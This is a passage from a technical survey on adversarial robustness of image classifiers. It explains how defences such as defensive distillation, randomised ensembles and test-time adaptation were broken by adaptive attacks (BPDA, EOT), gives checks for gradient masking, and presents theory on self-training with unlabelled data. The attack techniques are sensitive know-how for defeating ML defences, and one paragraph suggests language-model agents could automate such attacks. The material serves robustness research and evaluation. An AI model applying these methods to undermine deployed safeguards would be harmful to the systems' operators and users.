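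*Extending Defensive Distillation* tests the new version with black-box attacks from both defended and undefended surrogates, and reports that it is less vulnerable to transferred attacks and shows less gradient masking. Failed transfer attacks are weak evidence of robustness, as the section on testing explained. A harder test would be a white-box attack that aims for a wrong class while keeping the outlier class's score low. There appears to be no independent test of the extended version, so its robustness is unknown.

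*Enhanced Attacks on Defensively Distilled Deep Neural Networks* (2017) presents another attack on the original method. This one needs only the network's output probabilities. The paper states that distilled networks had resisted every published black-box attack, but this overlooks the surrogate attack and the high-confidence transfer test.

### What the case leaves open

The attacks show that distilling an ordinary teacher at high temperature on clean images, then deploying the student at temperature 1, doesn't make the student robust. They don't show that soft labels are useless for robustness. Neither training step included perturbed images, and the teacher was as vulnerable as any other network, so even a student that copied it perfectly would have had all of its adversarial examples.

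A perfect copy of an adversarially trained teacher would also be robust. But the student would have to match the teacher throughout the ball around each image, and training on clean images alone compares the two only at the centre. Experiments are needed to find out whether real students match closely enough, and they must use attacks that still work when the logits are large.

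## Why do apparent gains disappear under adaptive attacks?

Apparent gains disappear because many defences make a particular attack fail without removing the adversarial examples it was meant to find. Defensive distillation did this by saturating the softmax. Later defences did it with rounding, random choices, extra networks and updates to the model during use. An attacker who works out why the usual attack fails can often adapt it to find those examples.

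### What makes an attack adaptive

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, define an adaptive attack as one that an attacker designs after the defence is complete, using what they know about it. The attacker is limited only by the threat model, which specifies what they can see and how far they may change the image. If the defender then changes the defence, the attacker may adapt the attack again. Athalye and colleagues compare the final adaptive attack to a test set. A defender who has tuned a network against one attack can't use that attack as evidence of robustness, just as they can't use the training images to measure accuracy on new ones.

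A fixed suite such as AutoAttack can't replace adaptive attacks, because its designers had to guess in advance what a classifier would be like. Its gradient-based attacks assume that gradients lead towards adversarial examples, and Square assumes that the network's outputs for two queries are comparable. A defence that breaks either assumption can score well without being robust. Developers can also keep trying designs until one happens to pass. Croce and colleagues, who maintain RobustBench, invite adaptive attacks on its entries partly for this reason.

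### Three kinds of obfuscated gradients

Athalye and colleagues call gradient masking "obfuscated gradients" when it is caused by a defence's design. They found three kinds and developed a way to overcome each.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, usually because the defence includes a step with no useful derivative. Suppose the two-pixel classifier from the first section rounds each pixel to the nearest 0.1 before computing its score, $3x_1 - 4x_2 + 0.1$. A tiny change to a pixel doesn't change the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and PGD can't move. But with a budget of 0.06, an attacker can change the image from $(0.6,\ 0.4)$ to $(0.54,\ 0.46)$. This rounds to $(0.5,\ 0.5)$ and scores $-0.4$, so the classifier assigns the wrong class.

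Attackers can counter this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). They run the real defence to get its output, but replace the troublesome step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. Rounding changes an image only slightly, so the attacker can ignore it in the gradient calculation. The gradient then has the same signs as it would without rounding, and PGD moves directly to $(0.54,\ 0.46)$.

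Stochastic gradients come from defences that make random choices each time they classify an image. The gradient for one random choice may be useless for the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages over many choices $t$ at every step of the attack:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t\big[f(t(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \nabla_x f(t_j(x)).$$

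Averaging a few gradients per step can be enough to break a randomised defence. One such defence randomly switched off units in every layer, and its developers had tested it only against a single-step gradient attack. An attack that averaged ten gradients per step reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%.

Vanishing and exploding gradients arise when a defence repeats a computation many times, for example in a loop that cleans up the image before classification. Such a loop acts like an extremely deep network, so the gradient can shrink to almost zero or become extremely large. The attacker can write the image as $x = h(z)$ and choose $h$ so that the cleaning loop $g$ leaves the outputs of $h$ unchanged, $g(h(z)) = h(z)$. The attacker can then search over $z$ without differentiating the loop.

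Athalye and colleagues applied these ideas to the nine papers at ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven of the defenses relied on obfuscated gradients, and the attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. The table shows some of the results at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.031, or about 8/255.

| Defence | Kind of gradient | Accuracy its developers reported | Accuracy under the new attack |
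|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, CIFAR-10 | Shattered | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | Shattered | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding, ImageNet | Stochastic | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, CIFAR-10 | Vanishing | 46% | 9% |

Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. PixelDefend uses a generative model to move each image towards a more probable one. Defense-GAN, which was only partly broken, replaces an MNIST digit with the nearest image that a generator can produce. In theory, a perfect version would have 0% accuracy, because an attacker could submit adversarial images that the generator can produce, which the defence would leave unchanged. The real version finds the nearest image only approximately, so it altered these images too. A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded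 45% of the time.

The two remaining defences both used adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the accuracy their developers had claimed. One was the CIFAR-10 network by Mądry and colleagues, which had 47% accuracy at the same budget. Combining adversarial training with thermometer encoding gave only 30%, so the encoding made adversarial training worse. The developers of the combined defence had trained against a weak attack, and the network learned to resist little else. Robust self-training can fail in the same way, because its robustness also depends on the attack used to generate the training examples.

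### Defences that had already faced adaptive attacks

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defences whose developers tested them with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They chose thirteen defences from leading conferences and defeated every one. They say that almost all thirteen had already faced adaptive attacks, although their own case notes identify at least three that had not.

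Tramèr and colleagues reported on every defence they selected, and all thirteen failed. They chose the defences to illustrate different ideas, so this result doesn't estimate how often published defences fail. The attacks required no new techniques, and the defences' developers had access to the same tools but had used them badly.

Sometimes gains disappear because the original attack did not run for long enough. One defence, which trained several networks to disagree about the wrong classes, had a reported accuracy of 48.4% on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 0.01, measured with ten steps of PGD. Making the steps three times larger cut accuracy to 26%. Increasing the number of steps to 50 lowered it to 20%, and 250 steps lowered it to 10%. Running the attack three times per image left 7%. A different attack, which starts from a misclassified image and follows the decision boundary back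 towards the original, reduced accuracy to zero.

In other cases, the original attack averaged the wrong quantity. Mixup inference blends each image with randomly chosen others and averages the network's logits. Its developers ran PGD several times and averaged the finished perturbations, which left about 57% accuracy. However, averaging perturbations that each fail usually produces another that fails. Tramèr and colleagues instead attacked the whole blending procedure at every step, which reduced accuracy to 43.9%, compared with 42.5% for the network without the defence.

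An attack can also optimise the wrong objective. *The Odds are Odd*, a 2019 defence, tries to detect adversarial examples by adding noise to an image and measuring how much the logits change. It can detect images produced by PGD, which have unusually high confidence, and by the Carlini–Wagner attack, which are unusually close to the decision boundary. Tramèr and colleagues instead searched for a perturbation that gave the image the same logits as an ordinary photograph of another class. With EOT added, this attack fooled the classifier every time and the detector flagged none of the images, although its developers had claimed a detection rate of 71.4%.

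The k-winners-take-all defence of Xiao and colleagues, which caused problems for AutoAttack earlier, is designed to destroy gradients. It keeps only the $k$ largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the image can make the loss jump. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out these jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 noisy copies of the image at each step. Their attack reduced the robust accuracy of the adversarially trained version from a claimed 50.0% to 0.16%.

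One of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues tested resembled defensive distillation. Its training loss produced one logit near 0 and the others near −200. Dividing the logits by a constant, which had helped to break distillation, reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 24% to 18%. The network assigns an image to the class whose fixed centre is closest to the image's features. When Tramèr and colleagues pushed the features directly towards the wrong centres, accuracy fell below 0.5%. Rescaling the logits is a useful check on a distilled student, but a student that passes it may still be vulnerable.

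### A front end that fooled AutoAttack

Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, found extreme gradient masking in a network with no rounding and no long loops. They put a small denoising network in front of a fixed image classifier and trained the denoiser on adversarial examples. They trained it for at most one epoch with a tiny learning rate, around $10^{-6}$, so it hardly changed the image. The denoiser was fully differentiable and had a skip connection, which normally helps gradients pass through.

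They also built randomised ensembles, which answer each query with one of three networks chosen at random. The table shows accuracy on 500 CIFAR-10 images at a perturbation size of 8/255, with ordinary ResNet-18 classifiers.

| Classifier | PGD | Square | PGD that ignores the front end |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 0% | 1% | – |
| One network with a front end | 88% | 1% | 0% |
| Random choice of three networks | 2% | 76% | – |
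| Random choice of three, each with a front end | 89% | 74% | 3% |

The front end and the random choice together stopped both PGD and Square, but of these two attacks, the front end alone stopped only PGD and the random choice alone stopped only Square. AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks were more effective than plain PGD, but even combined with Square they left the last ensemble with 70% accuracy.

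Square probably failed because it keeps a change only if the margin shrinks. When each query may go to a different network, the margins before and after a change aren't comparable, so the search keeps bad changes and discards good ones. PGD worked despite the random choice because the three networks had the same architecture, and one perturbation usually fooled them all. It failed once the front end masked the gradients, and EOT didn't solve this because an average of misleading gradients can still be misleading.

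In their adaptive attack, Boytsov and colleagues omitted the front end when they computed the gradient, because it barely changes the image. This is a form of BPDA. An attacker who knew the architecture could think of it quickly, but AutoAttack has no mechanism for finding it.

One ensemble used classifiers that had already had adversarial training at a small budget, 2/255. With front ends and a random choice of three, it kept 90.8% accuracy (±2.5 points) under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 73.71% for the top CIFAR-10 network in the RobustBench guide by Croce and colleagues. Adversarial examples computed on the classifier alone cut the ensemble's accuracy to 18.2%, and what remained presumably came from the adversarial training. The "virtually zero accuracy under adaptive attacks" in the study's abstract refers to ensembles of ordinary classifiers, which had scored much lower under AutoAttack.

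RobustBench would reject these ensembles because they are random. A researcher who runs AutoAttack privately gets only a warning, which Boytsov and colleagues call easy to miss, and a suggestion to use a version for randomised defences, which contains no black-box attack. Removing the randomness doesn't fully prevent AutoAttack from overestimating robustness. A single network with the front end and 2/255 training had 41.0% accuracy under the full AutoAttack and 15.2% under the adaptive attack.

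### Classifiers that keep learning at test time

Some defences continue self-training after deployment. The network predicts labels for the test images and updates itself on those predictions before giving a final answer, which is meant to help it adapt to the attack. But the attacker has chosen these images because the network gets them wrong, so the predicted labels may be wrong.

The two-pixel classifier gives the attacked image $(0.55,\ 0.45)$ a score of $-0.05$, so its pseudo-label is B, although the image belongs to class A. Suppose one gradient step on this label, with a learning rate of 0.1, changes only the classifier's constant term. The constant falls from 0.1 to 0.051 and the score from $-0.05$ to $-0.099$, so the classifier becomes more confident in the wrong label. A larger batch might correct the error, but only if the other images move the constant in the opposite direction.

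An attacker who wants to anticipate the update faces a circular problem. The attacked images determine the updated network, and the updated network determines which images fool it. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction*, dealt with this by simulating the defender:

1. Attack the original network to get a batch of perturbed images.
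2. Run the defender's update on this batch to get a new network.
3. Find a new batch that fools all the networks produced so far.
4. Repeat, and submit the batch that does the most damage to the network trained on it.

In this threat model, the attacker knows the update rule but not the random numbers the defender will use. The next table compares AutoAttack examples computed on a fixed network with this kind of attack, or with a simpler attack where the simpler one worked better.

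| Defence on CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack on a fixed network, then transferred | Strongest attack | Comparison network without updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMC, ordinary network | 94.2% | 8.0% | 0% |
| RMC, adversarially trained network | 77.9% | 39.6% | 44.3% |
| DENT, network by Carmon and colleagues | 61.7% | 58.4% | 57.3% |
| Domain-adversarial training | 66.6% | 5.5% | 0% |
| Adversarial retraining | 72.1% | 54.1% | 45.3% |

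DENT is the closest of these to self-training. It adjusts the scale and shift settings in the network's normalisation layers to make its predictions more confident, much as training on its own pseudo-labels would. When its developers ran AutoAttack directly on the updating network, DENT seemed to add more than 20 points of robust accuracy. The network by Carmon and colleagues, for example, appeared to reach 80.1%. Chen and colleagues tested DENT with other attacks on seven networks. It never added as much as three points, and it slightly lowered robust accuracy on one network. Even the small gains are uncertain, because the figures for the fixed networks come from AutoAttack rather than the attacks used on DENT.

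RMC retrains the network before each answer on the stored training examples most similar to the test image. These examples have true labels, so RMC avoids wrong pseudo-labels, but it still made the adversarially trained network less robust. Domain-adversarial training uses labelled training images together with the unlabelled attacked ones, and learns features that look alike in both sets. Its accuracy was 54.0% against an attacker who anticipated only the latest update, but 5.5% against one who fooled all the earlier networks at once.

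Adversarial retraining was the exception, with a gain of almost nine points. The defender waits for the attacker's images and then repeats adversarial training from scratch with a new random seed. The gain seems to depend on the attacker not having the new weights. In the test Chen and colleagues describe, the attacker fools ten networks trained in the same way, but the eleventh makes somewhat different mistakes. An attacker who obtained the new weights could run PGD on them, and the advantage would probably disappear. Retraining for every batch would also take a lot of computation.

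*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) examined nine more defences that adjust either the network or the image before classifying it. All nine were less robust than reported, and four had less than half their reported accuracy. Four others were less robust than the fixed networks they were meant to protect. The defences made classification take 2 to 518 times as long.

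One of the nine defences uses pseudo-labels to change the image instead of training the network: it guesses a label, then alters the image to make the network more confident in that guess. Apart from rare rounding errors, this never changes the predicted class, so it can't correct a wrong guess. The defence's reported robust accuracy was 79.2%. The RayS attack uses only the predicted class, so inflated confidence doesn't affect it. Under RayS, robust accuracy was 66.6% both with and without the defence. Adversarial examples generated against the unprotected network lowered both figures to 63.7%.

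Another defence changes the image until two augmented copies of it get similar predictions. In the defence's original tests, FGSM was more effective than PGD, which suggested that the tests were unreliable because PGD is normally the stronger attack. Croce and colleagues attacked the intermediate images as well as the final one, and accuracy fell from 51.0% to 3.7%.

The most successful defence that cleans up images uses a generative model to remove noise from ten noisy copies of each one. It raised an ordinary classifier's accuracy from 0% to 33.7% under Croce and colleagues' attack, about half of the 69.7% the defence's developers had reported. Adversarial training gives better results, and the defence took 176 times as long as the classifier alone.

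Several developers tested their defences by running AutoAttack on a fixed network and submitting the resulting images to the defended one. This test was misleading because AutoAttack returns the original image when it finds no adversarial example, so more than half of the "attacked" images from a robust network can be clean. One defence had 60.9% accuracy on images obtained this way, but 52.2% when Croce and colleagues submitted the highest-loss images they could find, whether or not those images had fooled the fixed network.

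### Checking a self-trained or distilled classifier

Athalye and colleagues list several signs that an attack is failing for the wrong reason. Together with lessons from the later studies, they suggest the following checks for a student network:

1. Classify the same image twice and compare the logits. If they differ, something is still random. Boytsov and colleagues point out that a network left in training mode by accident keeps its dropout on and behaves like a randomised ensemble. This could easily happen with a student trained like Noisy Student.
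2. Run FGSM and PGD with the same budget and loss. Accuracy should be no higher under PGD. If it is, PGD is probably stuck.
3. Run Square, then try adversarial examples computed on the teacher. The student has learned to copy the teacher, so the teacher is a natural surrogate. Submit the perturbed images that failed to fool the teacher as well. If either attack beats PGD by a wide margin, the student's gradients are probably misleading.
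4. Increase the budget until accuracy reaches zero. If accuracy stops falling before then, the attack has stalled.
5. Try 100,000 random perturbations on images that survived PGD. If any of them fools the student, PGD missed an easy target. A student trained on random noise will probably pass this check whether or not it is robust.
6. For a distilled student, repeat PGD with the logits divided by the training temperature, and again with a loss that compares logits directly.
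7. If the student updates itself at test time, simulate the update inside the attack and compare the result with the same network without updates.

The fourth check follows from the range of pixel values, which run from 0 to 1. An $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image into the same flat grey square. The classifier must give them all the same label, which is right for only one class. With ten equally common classes, robust accuracy at this budget can't exceed 10%. At a budget of 1, the attacker can replace any image with any other, so robust accuracy is zero for every classifier that predicts more than one class.

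One defence studied by Tramèr and colleagues, an ensemble based on error-correcting codes, failed this check in its own paper. Its developers reported nearly 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5 and took the shape of the curve as evidence against gradient masking. A numerically unstable chain of logarithms and exponentials caused the failure. Removing it and making a few standard improvements to PGD reduced accuracy at 0.031 from 57% to under 5%. Boytsov and colleagues' networks also kept some accuracy at a budget of 1.

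These checks can expose a bad test, but passing them doesn't show that a network is robust. Tramèr and colleagues saw no clear warning signs in the published tests of the defense from *The Odds are Odd*, and then broke it completely. A warning sign can also be a false alarm, as when Square slightly outperformed AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks on a robust MNIST network.

### The case for standard tests

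The result of an adaptive attack depends on the attacker, which is a serious drawback. No single strategy worked on all thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues studied, and the most effective attack also varied among the nine that Croce and colleagues studied. There is no agreed point at which an attacker has tried hard enough, so two teams may get different results only because one is more skilled or patient. In the RobustBench guide, Croce and colleagues describe adaptive tests as time-consuming and "not standardized by definition". They argue that a fixed test is accurate in most cases if the benchmark accepts only suitable classifiers.

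Reproducing a defence can be hard too. For one of the nine test-time defences, researchers in the 2022 study had to train their own network and guess some undocumented settings. Their copy had 34.5% accuracy under the developers' attack, compared with the reported 50%. In another defence, the images in each batch affected one another, and the researchers used batches of 50 instead of 512 to fit the defence on one processor. They matched the developers' results under the old attacks before trying a new one, which makes the comparison more convincing.

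The results of adaptive attacks are hard to verify mainly when the attack fails, because anyone can check a successful attack by running its published adversarial examples on a deterministic network. Tramèr and colleagues released their attack code and offered it to the developers of all thirteen defences they attacked. All but one team accepted that the attacks worked, and the remaining team didn't reply. High accuracy under an adaptive attack can't be checked in this way, so a standard test is still useful for comparing networks that have survived adaptive attacks.

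The obstacles to adaptive testing have also changed. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues had to develop techniques such as BPDA. Two years later, Tramèr and colleagues could rely on existing tools, and the hard part was deciding how to use them. Test-time defences added computation as an obstacle, since an attack may have to run a slow defence thousands of times per image.

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks can't be automated, but their evidence concerns fixed attack programs and doesn't settle what language-model agents can do. An agent that reads a paper and its code, looks for a weak point, writes a loss function and revises it after each failure would be following roughly the same procedure they used by hand. A fair test would need defences with no published successful attack, because the attacks that broke their thirteen defences have been public for years.

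## Why should unlabelled images help robustness at all?

Unlabelled images help because robustness mostly requires a classifier to keep the same prediction when an image changes slightly, and it can learn this without the image's label. For one simple model of data, self-training can provably replace nearly all the extra labels that robust learning needs. The proof is about the number of labels needed, and it doesn't show that ordinary self-training makes a deep network robust.

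### Stability without labels

Robust error consists of ordinary mistakes and correct predictions that an attacker can change. Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, note that measuring a classifier's stability around an image requires no label. The CIFAR-10 network by Mądry and colleagues has 87% clean accuracy and 46% robust accuracy, so 13 points of its robust error are ordinary mistakes and 41 come from unstable predictions. Training on unlabelled images can reduce this larger part. Some labels are still necessary, because a classifier can be perfectly stable but useless if it gives every image the same answer.

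More images may help because adversarial training can make a network robust on its training images without making it as robust on new ones. In *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019) report a CIFAR-10 network with 100% robust accuracy on its 50,000 training images and 45.8% on test images.

### The Gaussian model

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied this problem in a model simple enough for exact proofs. Each example has a label $y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and $d$ pixel values drawn from

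$$x \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu,\ \sigma^2 I).$$

The two classes are therefore round clouds of points centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$. The learner doesn't know $\mu$ and has to estimate it. The simplest way is to flip the sign of every example from the negative class and take the average:

$$\hat\theta_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n y_i x_i.$$

The classifier then predicts the sign of $\hat\theta_n \cdot x$.

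The robust error of any linear classifier $\theta$ follows in three steps:

1. The classifier is right when $y\,(\theta \cdot x)$ is positive. This quantity has a normal distribution with mean $\mu \cdot \theta$ and standard deviation $\sigma\|\theta\|_2$.
2. As in the two-pixel example, the best $\ell_\infty$ attack moves every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction, which lowers the score by $\epsilon\|\theta\|_1$.
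3. The attack succeeds when the lowered score is negative, so the robust error is

$$\Phi(A - M), \qquad M = \frac{\mu \cdot \theta}{\sigma\|\theta\|_2}, \quad A = \frac{\epsilon\|\theta\|_1}{\sigma\|\theta\|_2}.$$

Here $M$ is the classifier's average margin and $A$ is the attacker's shift, both measured in standard deviations of the score. Without an attacker, $A$ is zero and the error is $\Phi(-M)$.

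Carmon and colleagues scale the model so that $\|\mu\|_2^2 = d$ and $\sigma^2 = \sqrt{n_0 d}$, where $n_0$ is roughly the number of labelled examples needed for fair clean accuracy. Take $n_0 = 10$, $d = 10^7$ and $\epsilon = 0.4$, and suppose that every entry of $\mu$ is 1 or −1. The noise on each pixel has a standard deviation of 100, so a single pixel gives almost no information about the class, although all ten million together give a great deal. The ideal classifier, $\theta = \mu$, has $M = 31.6$ and $A = 12.6$, and almost never fails even under attack.

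The averaging classifier has to work with a noisy estimate of $\mu$. Its margin is about $31.6/\sqrt{1 + \sigma^2/n}$, which gives the following accuracies:

| Labelled examples | Margin $M$ | Attacker's shift $A$ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 10.1 | 84% | 0% |
| 100 | 3.1 | 10.1 | 99.9% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 9.5 | 10.1 | 100% | 29% |
| 2,000 | 12.9 | 10.1 | 100% | 99.7% |

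Trained on 100 examples, the classifier is almost perfect on clean data but misclassifies nearly all adversarial inputs. Raising its robust accuracy takes about twenty times as much data.

### How many labels robust learning needs

The general results depend on the quantity $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}$, which is 160 in the example. Carmon and colleagues prove that the averaging classifier has an expected robust error of at most 0.1% if

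$$n \ge 4\, n_0\, \epsilon^2 \sqrt{d/n_0},$$

which is 6,400 labelled examples here. Schmidt and colleagues prove a limit in the other direction. In Carmon and colleagues' version, every learning method has an expected robust error of almost 50% or more if

$$n \le \frac{n_0\, \epsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}}{8 \log d}.$$

A classifier that always gives the same answer does about as well.

To see why this limit holds, suppose that the entries of $\mu$ are random draws from a standard normal distribution. After 12 examples, the learner's best estimate of a typical entry is about 0.035 in size, and the largest of the ten million estimates is about 0.19. The attacker may change each pixel by 0.4, so they can subtract the whole estimate from every positive example and add it to every negative one. Given what the learner knows, the two classes then have the same distribution, so no rule can tell them apart.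 This perturbation does not depend on the learning method.

The constants in these theorems are loose. In the example, the lower bound rules out success only up to about 12 labelled examples. Schmidt and colleagues derive it from a more exact formula, which rules out success up to about 44. The averaging classifier needs about 2,000, and neither result shows whether a better method could succeed with a few hundred. The guarantee of 6,400 holds only if 160 is larger than a constant that Carmon and colleagues don't specify, although the direct calculation in the table shows that 6,400 is more than enough in this case.

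### The self-training theorem

The learner needs more examples to find the direction of $\mu$ precisely. These can be unlabelled, because the two clouds together form one long cloud stretched along the line through $\mu$ and $-\mu$. A few labels are then enough to tell which class is at each end.

Carmon and colleagues prove that self-training can exploit this. The teacher is the average of $n_0$ labelled examples. It gives each unlabelled example $\tilde x_i$ a pseudo-label $\tilde y_i$, and the student is the average of $\tilde y_i \tilde x_i$ over all $\tilde n$ of them. The student's expected robust error is at most 0.1% if

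$$\tilde n \ge 288\, n_0\, \epsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}.$$

In the example, 10 labelled and 460,800 unlabelled examples can therefore replace 6,400 labelled ones. The same warning about an unspecified constant applies.

The proof works because wrong pseudo-labels and random noise affect the average differently. Write $e_i$ for the noise in example $i$. The student's weights are then

$$\gamma\mu + \frac{\tilde y_1 e_1 + \dots + \tilde y_{\tilde n} e_{\tilde n}}{\tilde n}.$$

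Here $\gamma$ is the share of correct pseudo-labels minus the share of wrong ones. A teacher with 84% accuracy gives $\gamma = 0.68$. Wrong pseudo-labels shrink the signal to 68% of its length but leave its direction unchanged, and a linear classifier's predictions depend only on direction. The noise term shrinks as $\tilde n$ grows, so for large $\tilde n$ the student's weight vector points almost exactly along $\mu$.

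The student needs $1/\gamma^2$ times as many examples to make up for a weaker signal, or about 2.15 times as many here. Around 4,300 unlabelled examples would then be as useful as 2,000 labelled ones. The theorem's figure is about a hundred times higher because the proof makes much weaker assumptions about the teacher. The proof allows for a teacher that is wrong a third of the time and for a somewhat unlucky sample, which together guarantee only $\gamma \ge 1/6$. This multiplies the requirement by 36, and a further allowance for random variation doubles it.

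However, the teacher's mistakes depend on the noise. If the noise in a data point points along the teacher's weights, the teacher is more likely to give the matching pseudo-label, so the student inherits some of the teacher's error. In this model, the effect is confined to one direction out of ten million, and in the example it adds a false component only about 2% as long as the signal.

Uesato and colleagues independently proved a similar theorem, in which one labelled example and $c\,\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}$ unlabelled ones give a robust error of at most 1%, where $c$ is a constant. They assume much less noise, with $\sigma$ at most $d^{1/4}/32$, so a teacher trained on a single example already makes almost no mistakes. Carmon and colleagues' theorem is more informative about wrong pseudo-labels because it allows many of them. *Robust Alignment* (2026) reuses the Gaussian model with another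 estimator and also finds that about $\sqrt{d}$ extra unlabelled examples close the gap between clean and robust learning.

### Irrelevant images

Unlabelled images from the internet often show none of the classes. Carmon and colleagues model this by letting only a fraction $\alpha$ of the unlabelled examples come from the two clouds. The rest are pure noise centred at zero. Their pseudo-labels are meaningless, but they still count in the average, so the signal shrinks from $\gamma\mu$ to $\alpha\gamma\mu$ while the noise stays the same. The sufficient number of unlabelled examples becomes

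$$\tilde n \ge \frac{288\, n_0\, \epsilon^2}{\alpha^2}\sqrt{d/n_0}.$$

If half the examples are relevant, the total needed rises fourfold, to about 1.8 million in the running example. About 920,000 of these are relevant, twice as many as before, so adding irrelevant examples increases the number of relevant ones needed. Carmon and colleagues also show that, for some $\mu$, self-training fails if the total is smaller than this by a large enough constant factor, so the $1/\alpha^2$ is not just a weakness of the proof.

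With a fixed collection, the student learns as much as it would from $\alpha^2\tilde n$ relevant examples. For 500,000 examples of which 20% are relevant, this is only 20,000. This may help explain why mostly irrelevant images made stability training worse in the CIFAR-10 experiment described earlier, although real irrelevant images are not pure noise. Pictures of toy cars, for example, could consistently push the student in the same wrong direction. Carmon and colleagues' result extends to irrelevant examples with their own pattern only if that pattern overlaps little with $\mu$.

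### Why the theorem doesn't justify plain self-training

In the theorem, the student averages pseudo-labelled data, and neither it nor the teacher trains on adversarial examples. This works because a linear classifier in the Gaussian model becomes robust once its margin is large enough. Carmon and colleagues say that standard and robust accuracy "align" in this model.

The margin has to be very large, however. In the example, a linear classifier is certain to withstand most attacks only if its margin exceeds 12.6, which corresponds to about one clean error in $10^{36}$ examples, too few for any test set to confirm. Carmon and colleagues' plain self-trained student reached 96.4% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, which would correspond to a margin of only 1.8 in the example. So even the theory gives no reason to expect that student to be robust, and its robust accuracy was 0%.

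Many different deep networks fit the same pseudo-labelled images, and an ordinary loss does not favour the ones that are stable between those images. The averaging classifier avoids this problem, but for their experiments with deep networks, Carmon and colleagues replaced the averaging step with a robust loss. The theorem supports using unlabelled images in place of extra labelled ones, while the evidence for the robust loss is experimental.

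### Beyond Gaussian data

Robust learning doesn't always need more data. Schmidt and colleagues also studied a model in which every pixel is either $+1$ or $-1$ and is slightly more likely than not to match its class. Rounding each pixel to the nearer of the two values undoes any perturbation smaller than 1. With this step, a single labelled example is enough to reach a robust error of at most 1%, while a purely linear classifier needs many more. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, and a similar thresholding layer greatly reduced the number of training images a robust network needed on that dataset, but it made no clear difference on CIFAR-10.

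Other theorems make no assumption about how the data are distributed. They usually measure the complexity of a set of classifiers by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that the classifiers can label in every possible way. *A Characterization of Semi-Supervised Adversarially Robust PAC Learnability* (Attias, Hanneke and Mansour, 2022) uses a stricter version, in which a classifier must give the chosen label to every perturbed image around each point. This stricter dimension is never larger than the VC dimension and can be far smaller.

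Their algorithm follows the same three steps as robust self-training. If some classifier in the set has no robust error, the number of labels needed depends only on the smaller dimension, apart from logarithmic factors. For any $n$, there are sets of classifiers for which a constant number of labels is enough, but a method without unlabelled data needs $n$ labels.

The guarantee is much weaker when no classifier in the set is perfectly robust. This applies to image classifiers, since no known network is perfectly robust on CIFAR-10. If the best classifier in the set has a robust error of $\eta$, the algorithm guarantees only an error of at most about $3\eta$ with this small number of labels. For $\eta = 20\%$, that is 60%, which is worse than the 50% error from always giving the same answer in a balanced two-class problem. Attias and colleagues prove that no method with so few labels can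 guarantee an error below about $1.5\eta$. Getting close to $\eta$ can take many more labels.

*Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) uses unlabelled data without pseudo-labels. Its algorithm lists every labelling of the unlabelled examples that some classifier could fit robustly, keeps one classifier for each, and uses the labelled examples to choose among them. The list would be far too long for a deep network, so this is a result about how many labels are needed, not a practical training method.

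A newer result seems to contradict the Gaussian model. In *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026) prove that robust learning needs no more labelled examples than ordinary learning, up to a constant factor, when the guarantee must hold for every distribution and every kind of perturbation. They credit Montasser with reaching the same result slightly earlier for the case where a perfectly robust classifier exists. Their method trains many robust classifiers, each on a random subset that contains half the data on average, and takes a majority vote.

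The two results are compatible because one covers every distribution and the other covers only Gaussian data. Linear classifiers of the kind used here have a VC dimension of $d$, so in the case above, a guarantee for every distribution would take on the order of ten million examples, with or without an attacker. The Gaussian data are much easier than this worst case, since ten examples give fair clean accuracy and a few thousand give robustness. The gap between the sample sizes for clean accuracy and robustness appears only when ordinary learning is easy, which is also when a teacher can produce good pseudo-labels from few labels.

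### Why self-training can also protect clean accuracy

Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, and there are two main explanations. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the classes form stripes and perturbations change the true class, so accuracy and robustness conflict even with unlimited data. Raghunathan and colleagues object that small perturbations of photographs don't change what a person sees, so an accurate and robust classifier must exist. They attribute the lost accuracy to too few training examples.

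A 2019 example uses a staircase function. The inputs are mostly whole numbers, and the correct output is the input rounded to the nearest whole number. Suppose the training set contains only the inputs 2 and 7. Ordinary training can fit a straight line, which gives the right answers at 3, 4, 5 and 6. Adversarial training must also keep the output flat just around 2 and 7, and the smoothest curve that does this gives about 2.5 at 3 and 6.5 at 6. Keeping the output flat there is correct, but with only two training points it makes the predictions between them worse.

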